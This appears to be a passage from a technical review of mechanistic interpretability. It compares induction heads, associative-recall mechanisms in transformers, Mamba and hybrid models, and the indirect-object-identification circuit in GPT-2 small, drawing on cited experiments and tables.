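*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) adapts the setup of Stander and colleagues to operations such as *aba*⁻¹. Chughtai and colleagues had expected this operation to need a second hidden layer because it involves two multiplications.

The networks that departed from the unified account are harder to classify. Their individual neurons look like those of the other networks but don't fit together as the formula requires, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand how these networks reach high accuracy. They speculate that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, much as the neurons in modular addition approximate an integral. If so, these networks may use a rougher version of the same algorithm, but nobody has proved this yet.

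## Induction heads across transformer language models

Researchers ran the modular addition networks on every possible input, but language models have too many possible inputs for this. They therefore often compare language models by taking a mechanism worked out in a small model and checking whether it recurs in others. One of the most widely studied of these is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

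### How two heads continue a repeated name

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a model might continue with "Susie". The model could have memorized that "Susie" often follows "Granny", but it can also find the answer in the text. If each word is one token, two attention heads in different layers are enough:

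1. At "Susie", a previous-token head attends to the word before it and adds a copy of "Granny" to the residual stream. The vector at that position now encodes both "Susie" and the word that came before it.
2. At the second "Granny", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with the preceding word stored at each earlier position. The match is at "Susie".
3. The induction head copies "Susie" from that position and raises its logit.

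The matching step can be written in the notation used earlier for attention. If *P* is the matrix with which the previous-token head copies, the stream at position *j* contains *x_j* + *P x_{j−1}*. The induction head's score between positions *i* and *j* then includes the term

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, P\, x_{j-1},$$

which is large when the current token is the same as the one before position *j*. The token at *j* has no effect on this term, but it is the one that the head copies. A head in the first layer can't do this alone because its score for a position depends only on the current token and the token at that position, not on the one before it.

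The rule that induction heads follow doesn't depend on the specific words, so it also works for pairs that never occurred in training. Gonon and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with random vectors instead of words, which left nothing to memorize. Every model that solved the task had a previous-token head and an induction head, in both Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs with 2 to 32 layers. The researchers then froze the attention blocks of one model and retrained only its input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task, which suggests that its heads weren't specific to the original data.

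### How researchers identify induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour because they couldn't yet trace the mechanism through the weights of models with MLPs. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. On this input, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

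Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a standard score for the attention pattern. With 50 random tokens *r₁* to *r₅₀* and their repeats *r′₁* to *r′₅₀*, it amounts to

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}},$$

where *a* is the attention that the head pays from the repeated token to the one that followed its first occurrence. They average this over 1,000 sequences. A perfect induction head would score 1.

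Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately, by checking whether a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In small models without MLPs, the results agreed well with a measure computed from the weights alone. This measure is the sum of the eigenvalues of the head's copying matrix divided by the sum of their absolute values. It equals 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive, which generally means that attending to a token makes that token more likely.

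In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token but make it less likely. A survey that measures only attention would count them as induction heads.

### The 2022 survey

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLPs. Six were larger models from Anthropic, with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, usually within the first few billion tokens. At the same time, the loss briefly fell faster than before, producing a visible bump in the loss curve.

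They also measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, and called this difference the in-context learning score. The score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in the same window and then stayed nearly constant. A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and their score barely improved.

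Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's:

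$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets α, and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. This change makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer can perform induction. One-layer models with this change also went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence came from ablations, which showed that nearly all of the in-context learning score in small models without MLPs depended on induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLPs, because a head can affect the score through interactions with later MLP layers. The main ablations also held all attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't show how much the induction heads relied on previous-token heads to find matching tokens.

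Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the larger models, so their evidence there was correlational. Testing every head on 10,000 examples at every checkpoint took a lot of compute, and the amount grew faster than the size of the model. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, compared with 200 for each small one, so they couldn't time the changes precisely. They suggested that models might learn to combine heads across layers in general during the transition, in which case other mechanisms could have appeared at the same time and caused much of the improvement in in-context learning.

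The survey is also limited as evidence of universality because it covered one training run per model, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The small models did behave similarly when trained on a second dataset consisting only of books. Outside replications published with the paper also found induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and in two-layer models at Redwood Research. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a head scoring at least 0.869 in each of eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. There is now little doubt that transformers trained on text generally develop heads with this attention pattern.

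### Two ways to find the match

Induction heads can produce the same attention pattern through different steps. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. In the example, "Granny" is token 1, "Susie" is token 2, and the second "Granny" is token 8, counting the full stop. An earlier head at token 8 attends to the first "Granny" and copies its position, 1. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 2, "Susie".

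An interchange intervention could distinguish this mechanism from the one that uses a previous-token head, which neither the attention score nor the copying score can do. If an experimenter overwrites the record of the preceding word stored at "Susie", replacing "Granny" with "Uncle", a model that relies on that record should lose the match, while a model that relies on positions should be unaffected. Both models find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed, so they share an algorithm at that level of description. They differ at a finer level, because one stores the preceding word at every position and the other computes an address.

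Pointer arithmetic requires positional information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds this information to its embeddings, but the models in the 2022 survey don't, so they can't use this method. Olsson and colleagues don't say how much of GPT-2's induction works this way.

Heads that use the standard mechanism also vary in how much context they match, from one preceding token to several. Adam Scherlis at Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealized ones and measured how much of the loss from ablating each head this recovered. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. The simple induction rule recovered about 65% for the induction head, and matching two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

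### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy literally. One attended from words in a German sentence to the corresponding words in English and French versions. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads met the definition of an induction head on random tokens, though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally.

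Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that literal copying and copying by meaning are largely done by different heads. They used activation patching to see what each head copies in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. One of their examples is "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the repeated word and patched it into a prompt where the word had not appeared earlier. A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w". A head that also raises the probability of "ax", the token after that, is probably copying the whole word.

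The heads that most affected single-token copying were mostly different from those that most affected whole-word copying, and the two scores weren't correlated across all heads. Heads that copied single tokens usually attended to the next token, as in ordinary induction. Heads that copied whole words, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, usually attended to the word's last token. At least one head in Llama-2-7b attended to both.

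Ablations supported the distinction between concept heads and token heads. Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7b impaired its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy text literally. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy lists of English words. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. After a similar ablation, Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b.

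The concept heads appear to copy meanings that aren't tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". A model can therefore repeat an English word by copying either its tokens or its meaning, and a test with ordinary words may not show which it did. Random tokens isolate literal copying, so a survey based on them can miss the concept heads.

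### Timing, position and number

Standard induction depends on a previous-token head, so Trott's measurements of previous-token attention show how consistent one half of the circuit is when only the seed changes. For each head in his Pythia models, which had 14 to 410 million parameters, he averaged the attention from each token to the one before it in ten English stories:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

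The highest value in each model followed nearly the same course during training. A single curve fitted to all the models, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token attention appeared earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott had few checkpoints after step 1,000, so the later part of each curve is less precise.

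Even among the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, previous-token attention showed only a loose tendency to peak in the middle layers.

Induction heads also vary in position. In the 2022 survey, they were in the last layer of small models without MLPs, but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B at layer 15 of 26, and others from layer 4 to layer 22.

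Estimates of how many heads share the work depend on what researchers count. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports small circuits in five models:

| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 3–6 | 144 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 | 1.6% |

The paper concludes that the circuit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of heads. The two OLMo models fit this conclusion, but the two Pythia models don't. The larger Pythia model has a third as many heads as the smaller one, and its circuit takes up a similar share of them. The GPT-2 figure also depends on the threshold for including a head in the circuit.

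*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports a different pattern in Pythia, where high induction scores were spread over many heads and the number of such heads grew from the 160-million to the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5 models, fewer heads had high scores, and these were concentrated in the middle and later layers. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. But the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two families also differ in training data and other respects. Gemma-2-2B also uses grouped-query attention, yet its induction heads are spread over much of its depth.

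### Whether the heads do the same job

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested this on 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

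To find function-vector heads, researchers studying 12 language models averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then gave the model prompts with the example answers shuffled, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on this measure did not overlap with the top 2% on induction. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two properties were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, and vice versa.

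This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared any that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above one billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Because both tests spared the heads that ranked high on both scores, they don't show what those heads contribute.

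The disagreement with the 2022 survey stems partly from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predicted the 500th token than the 50th, rather than accuracy on tasks with examples. On their measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects in Olsson and colleagues' small models, although the two studies used different models and ablation methods.

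Some heads also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier scored high on induction, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) takes a related approach, using training data in which induction can't predict the right token.

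Yin and Steinhardt think their results challenge strong universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with scale. The results are evidence against the idea that small and large models learn from examples in the same way. They are weaker evidence that induction itself differs between models, since induction heads could carry out the same steps in every model while other heads take over more of the tasks.

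Even for literal copying, a high induction score doesn't predict how much a model depends on a head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head clearly impaired copying in OPT-125m and Pythia-160m and had a smaller effect in Pythia-410m. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not statistically significant, despite their high scores. The GPT-2 models may have other heads that can take over, and setting a head's output to zero is a crude form of ablation. Still, after finding an induction head in a new model, researchers need further experiments on that model to learn what the head contributes.

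## How state-space and recurrent models recall compared with attention

Recurrent models can also continue a repeated sequence, although they have no attention heads. Most of the evidence on whether they follow the same steps as a transformer comes from associative recall, in which a model must return the value that was paired with a given key earlier in the input. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the letters are keys and the digits are values. The final C is the query, and the right answer is 3, the digit that followed the earlier C. Each string pairs keys and values afresh, so the model has to read the answer from the string.

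In the multi-query version, several queries follow the pairs, with filler tokens in between. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that starts with the pairs "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then repeats B, C and A as queries. The model should output 3 at the second B, 7 at the second C and 6 at the second A. Simran Arora and colleagues introduced this version in 2023. Performance on it distinguished attention from designs that need less compute and predicted much of the gap between them in language modelling, according to the summary in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026).

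### What a fixed-size state can hold

A transformer's memory grows with the text, but a recurrent model has to store each key-value pair in its fixed-size state before the input indicates which pair will be needed.

A simple count shows why this limits it. There are *Vⁿ* possible strings of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*, and a model that can copy any of them must end up in a different state for each. A state of *S* numbers with *b* bits each has 2^(*Sb*) possible values, so

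$$Sb \ge n\log_2 V.$$

With a vocabulary of 1,024, each token takes 10 bits, so a state of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 random tokens. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) makes the capacity argument against state-space models and concludes that transformers are better at copying. Koren and colleagues prove a similar limit for recall. In any model with a fixed-size state, the number of bits in the state must grow at least in proportion to the number of pairs to be recalled times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

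They also worked out how Mamba uses its state. They reduced it to a linear core, in which the state is a matrix and each pair adds one term to it. If *k_i* and *v_i* are the vectors for the *i*th key and value, the state and the answer to a query *q* are

$$H=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad Hq=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q).$$

If the key vectors are at right angles to each other, only the matching key has a non-zero product with the query, and the model gets back exactly the right value. But that takes as many dimensions as there are possible keys. With fewer, the keys overlap. Suppose the four keys in the first example have only two dimensions, with A at (1, 0), C at (0, 1), F at (0.71, 0.71) and D at (0.71, −0.71). Querying C returns the vector for 3 in full, plus 0.71 times the vector for 9 and minus 0.71 times the vector for 1. The right value is still the largest part, but each additional pair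 adds noise.

Koren and colleagues compare this to a hash table, which stores items under short codes that sometimes clash. They tested the account on a trained linear Mamba by multiplying its weight matrices together in combinations that don't depend on the arbitrary choice of internal coordinates. The products had the structure predicted for a model that compares the query only with the token before each stored value. When they projected the state back onto the vocabulary, they could see the original pairs.

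Their formula for the probability of correct recall, with *N_f* pairs, an embedding of *D* dimensions and *N* state dimensions, is

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *a* is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several. For *V* = 1,024, *D* = 64, *N* = 16 and one query, it gives 97% with 16 pairs, 81% with 32, 44% with 64 and 15% with 128. Trained linear models followed the curve closely, and so did the full Mamba once the researchers had adjusted *a*. They report the best seed at each size, so the formula describes what a model can hold and not what training usually achieves. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy also fell as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

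### Seven architectures on the same task

Arora and colleagues trained small networks of seven designs on associative recall and used interchange interventions to see how each solved it. Each string had 32 key-value pairs, from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, followed by one query. The main networks had two layers. The designs were ordinary attention, Mamba, DeltaNet, Based, BaseConv, and the older H3 and Hyena. DeltaNet erases what its state holds for a key before writing a new value. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. BaseConv has only convolutions.

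The experiment first changes the queried key where it appears among the pairs. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", this means replacing the first C with another letter, after which the model can no longer find the answer. The researchers then restore the original activation between the two layers, at one position at a time:

- If restoring it at the value (the 3) brings the answer back, the first layer had attached the key to its value, as a previous-token head does. Arora and colleagues count this as induction.
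- If restoring it at the query (the last C) works, the first layer had already done the whole lookup. They call this direct retrieval.
- If restoring it at the key (the first C) works, the second layer does the whole lookup.

The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for networks with 256 dimensions.

| Architecture | Intact | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
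|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based used induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena appeared to make the association only at the last position. H3 appeared to do the same at this size, but its probabilities are so low that there is hardly any mechanism to locate. BaseConv did almost as well with the wrong key as with the right one, so it had barely learned to use the key.

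Results from networks with one layer supported the distinction. Mamba's accuracy was 96% with one layer and 91% with two, whereas attention and Based failed with one layer because their method needs two. The architecture didn't completely determine the method, though, since a Mamba network with 32 dimensions did its lookup in the second layer instead of the first.

### Induction inside a short convolution

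Based on these results, Mamba and the transformer seem to use different algorithms. But the interventions were made between layers. Within a layer, Mamba first applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and then passes the result to the state. Interventions between layers therefore cannot detect an association as the convolution makes it.

Arora and colleagues therefore varied the width of the convolution. Mamba couldn't learn the task with no convolution or with a width of 1, which lets each token see only itself, but it could with a width of 2, which adds the previous token. The Based model also failed when they replaced its short convolutions with long ones. But a short convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena has one too.

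They then restored activations inside the layer, at the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's information to the *next* key, F in the example. The state therefore received the C and the 3 together, one token late. In the tenth, the second layer's convolution carried that information to the key's own value. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, because it joins each key to its value and retrieves the value afterwards.

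This reverses their first conclusion, although the networks are the same. The earlier test checked for the joined pair at the value's position between layers, where a transformer has to store it but Mamba doesn't have to. The joining step can also be added to a transformer. Olsson and colleagues mixed each attention key with the previous one, in effect adding a convolution of width 2, and the transformer could then perform induction in one layer.

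Researchers disagree about how much a recurrent model needs the convolution. Boesch and Wee report that Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) recovered much of Mamba's recall without it by tuning the learning rate, which suggests that the convolution mainly makes the solution easier to learn. Boesch and Wee tested this in one-layer networks with 1,024 numbers in the state and 32 pairs to recall. At a shared learning rate, a gated DeltaNet scored 52% without a convolution and 98% with one. Tuning raised these scores to 87% and nearly 100%. Their Mamba-2 network scored 15% without the convolution and 59% with it, and no learning rate they tried raised the score without it above 17%.

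The objection seems right for DeltaNet but not for Mamba-2, at least at this scale. The work is a preliminary preprint, and its version of Mamba-2 trained less well than the official one, which scored 87% on the same task. The convolution also accounted for most of the apparent difference between types of recurrence. DeltaNet's erasing step is one of a class of updates that can mix the state's dimensions. In RWKV-7, a related cell, turning on such an update improved recall by 32 percentage points without a convolution but by only 3 with one.

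Mamba can also recall without convolutions on a different task. Arora and colleagues designed a variant, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates tree-shaped strings and the model has to output the parent of a given symbol. The two symbols may be several tokens apart, as "John" and "chicken" are in "John decided to have chicken", so a rule based on adjacent positions fails. Most architectures kept their earlier method. But Mamba networks without convolutions learned this task too, scoring 93% at 256 dimensions, and restoring the activation at the value brought back most of their performance. They had learned the same two-layer induction as a transformer, using their state to do what a previous-token head does.

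The same architecture can therefore learn either method, depending on the task and on which components it has. The evidence is slightly less clear than for the original task, because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others and models can partly guess. When the researchers held out some pairs from training, every architecture did worse on them, and attention's accuracy fell from 96% to 68%.

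### Recall circuits in pretrained Mamba models

These networks learned only recall. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues instead looked for an induction circuit in a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters and compared it with the known transformer circuit. They gave the model random sequences of the form A B … A, in which it should predict B. They then used path patching, which replaced the value of one part of the model at a time with its value from a sequence containing a different B.

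1. They patched the state in each of the 24 layers just before the second A. In layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. In layer 20, it lowered the logit by at most 2.
2. They patched the input to layer 17's state at each position. Only the token after B mattered much, and patching it lowered the logit by 9 to 17.
3. They patched the input to layer 17's convolution. Corrupting either A or B at its own position was enough to lower the logit by 8 or more.

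The convolution thus gathers A and B and writes them into the state one token after B, and the model reads them out at the second A. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this delay "off by one" and conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm apart from this small difference. They compare the two circuits only qualitatively. They also treat most other layers as irrelevant, although patching layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, more than patching layer 20 did at those distances. The model may therefore use an additional route for longer gaps.

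Arora and colleagues found the same delay in small networks trained only on recall, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run. Wang, Ge and colleagues couldn't explain the delay, and the algorithm doesn't require it. A convolution of width 2 no longer reaches the key at the token after the value, so a single layer with such a convolution has to store the pair at the value itself. Koren and colleagues found that these networks achieve nearly perfect recall. The delay seems to be an implementation detail that wider convolutions allow and that training tends to produce for unknown reasons.

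The same delay appears in indirect-object identification, where the model has to pick the name that isn't repeated. Wang, Ge and colleagues patched the inputs to the state in each layer and found that each name entered the state at the token after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied the task in a larger model with 370 million parameters. It was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. They partially reverse-engineered its circuit using techniques developed for transformers, including an automatic method that scores the connections between components separately at each token position. This shows that these techniques also work on Mamba, but not that Mamba uses the same circuit as transformers.

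Before comparing circuits, Wang, Ge and colleagues compared features using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. For each feature in the transformer Pythia-160M, they found the Mamba feature whose activity was most correlated with it. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds. However, the closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, which any language model with the same vocabulary would probably have.

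*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a more general retrieval mechanism that appears in both kinds of model. A gather head condenses a segment of the input, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into a single representative token. A later aggregate head uses these summaries to retrieve the information needed to answer the prompt. Models based on state-space layers have the same two stages as transformers, but the patterns are smoother. Gathering resembles the step that joins a key to its value, extended from two tokens to a longer passage.

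### Models that combine both

Many recent language models are hybrids that place an attention layer after every few recurrent ones, so recall can be split between the two kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies how this happens in Qwen3.5, which uses gated DeltaNets as its recurrent layers, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them.

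Researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn. However many recurrent layers they kept, the model performed at chance until they included attention layer 19. The three recurrent layers just before it determine what it looks up. When the researchers copied the output of those three layers at the last token of a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying only the layers' recurrent state worked equally well. Further tests showed that these layers mainly shape the attention layer's query and have little effect on the keys it searches.

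Removing the same three layers reduced the share of layer 19's attention on the right entry from 83% to 6% but did not reduce accuracy on these prompts. Later attention layers compensated, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

Zeng and colleagues then moved these recurrent blocks from one model family to the other, an unusually direct test of whether two networks do the same thing. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations and left all the original weights unchanged.

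| Block from | Placed in | Accuracy with the block removed | With only a linear map in its place | With the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 14% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 46% |

Neither the linear maps alone nor a transplanted block with its recurrent part switched off accomplished much, so the recurrent computation must have transferred. This is good evidence that gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers can play the same role in forming a query. The exception is the last row, for which the researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after layer 19, where its own block gives 75%. Granite 4.0 7B divides the work between two blocks with an attention layer between them, and running the two blocks in sequence without that layer didn't reproduce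 it. The number of blocks involved also varies with model size within the Qwen3.5 family. A single block directs the lookup in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but several blocks do so together in the 27-billion and 35-billion models.

The swaps compare one type of recurrent layer with another and don't test whether a recurrent layer could replace the attention layer that does the lookup. In both families, the models learned to use attention for the lookup.

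### Whether this is one algorithm

Described as "store each key with its value, match the query against the keys, retrieve the value", recall works in the same way in the transformers and Mamba models examined here. A previous-token head or a short convolution does the joining, and an induction head or a recurrent state does the rest. The similarity even extends to the formulas. In a simplified form, the two models compute

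$$\text{attention: } \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(k_i\cdot q)\,v_i, \qquad \text{linear recurrence: } \Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)q=\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i.$$

Attention and the recurrence both compute a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Without attention's softmax, the results would be identical, but the order of the steps would still differ. Attention compares the query with the keys before summing, so it must store every key-value pair until the query arrives, whereas the recurrence sums first and can then discard the individual pairs.

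The softmax prevents attention from doing the same, and it has a large effect on accuracy. In the earlier example with two-dimensional keys, the query C scored 1 against its own key and 0.71 against F's. The linear model therefore gives the wrong value 71% as much weight as the right one, and scaling up all the scores doesn't change that ratio. If a transformer multiplies its scores by 20 before the softmax, the wrong value's weight falls to about 0.3% of the right one's. Mamba and DeltaNet layers also have gates and erasing steps that reduce this interference, but they can't remove the limit on how much the state can hold.

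Interventions could also distinguish the two. Overwriting the stored vectors at one value's position in a transformer changes only that pair, while overwriting a recurrent state changes all of them. An experimenter could change a single pair in the recurrent state by subtracting its term and adding another, but this leaves the other pairs nearly unchanged only if there are few enough for their keys to be nearly orthogonal. A recurrent model would therefore pass a test for separately stored pairs when its state holds few pairs and fail when it holds many, even though its update rule is the same.

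The coarse description is therefore not enough to predict when recall will fail. In Arora and colleagues' tests with 32 pairs, attention networks were essentially perfect at every size from 32 dimensions up. At 16 dimensions they failed too, and did worse than Based. Mamba improved steadily with size but never caught up with attention. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, a Mamba-2 network with a fixed state recalled every answer with 8 pairs, 76% with 16 and 64% with 32, averaged over three seeds.

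A recurrent network that fails at recall may have the capacity to run the algorithm but not have learned it. Boesch and Wee also gave two-layer networks only four pairs, followed by a stretch of distracting tokens and then a query. Attention got every answer right, while three recurrent designs did no better than chance, even with strings of just 64 tokens. One of the three was the gated DeltaNet with a convolution, which had recalled 98% of answers with 32 pairs. Its accuracy would have declined with distance if its state were slowly fading, but it didn't. When the researchers trained the same architecture with the query at varying distances from the pairs, seven of ten seeds learned the task, compared with one of ten trained only at the full distance.

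## The indirect-object-identification circuit across language models

Researchers worked out the circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small before looking for it in Mamba, and several teams have since compared it with circuits in other transformers. The task has an obvious algorithm. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can list the names so far (John, Mary, John), drop the repeated name, and output the remaining one.

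### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. For the patched values, they used sentences with three unrelated names, in which nothing is repeated. In forward order, the circuit works like this:

1. At "and", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
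2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the "and" after it. Both signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At "to", the last word, S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They use it to change the queries of the name-mover heads.
4. The name-mover heads, also at "to", now attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". They copy "Mary" to the output, which raises its logit.

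The name movers seem to copy names in general. When the researchers passed the vector for a name through a name mover's copying matrix, that name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The induction heads would ordinarily promote the word that followed "John" last time, which is "and", but here later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

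The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from both the word "John" and the position where it first appeared, but position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So at a fine level of detail, the algorithm is closer to "find where the repeated name first occurred and avoid that place" than to "drop the repeated name".

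Two other types of head complicate this account. Negative name movers attend to names, as name movers do, but lower the logits of the names they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Backup name movers replace the ordinary ones so well that removing all the ordinary ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The researchers suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the model robust in this way.

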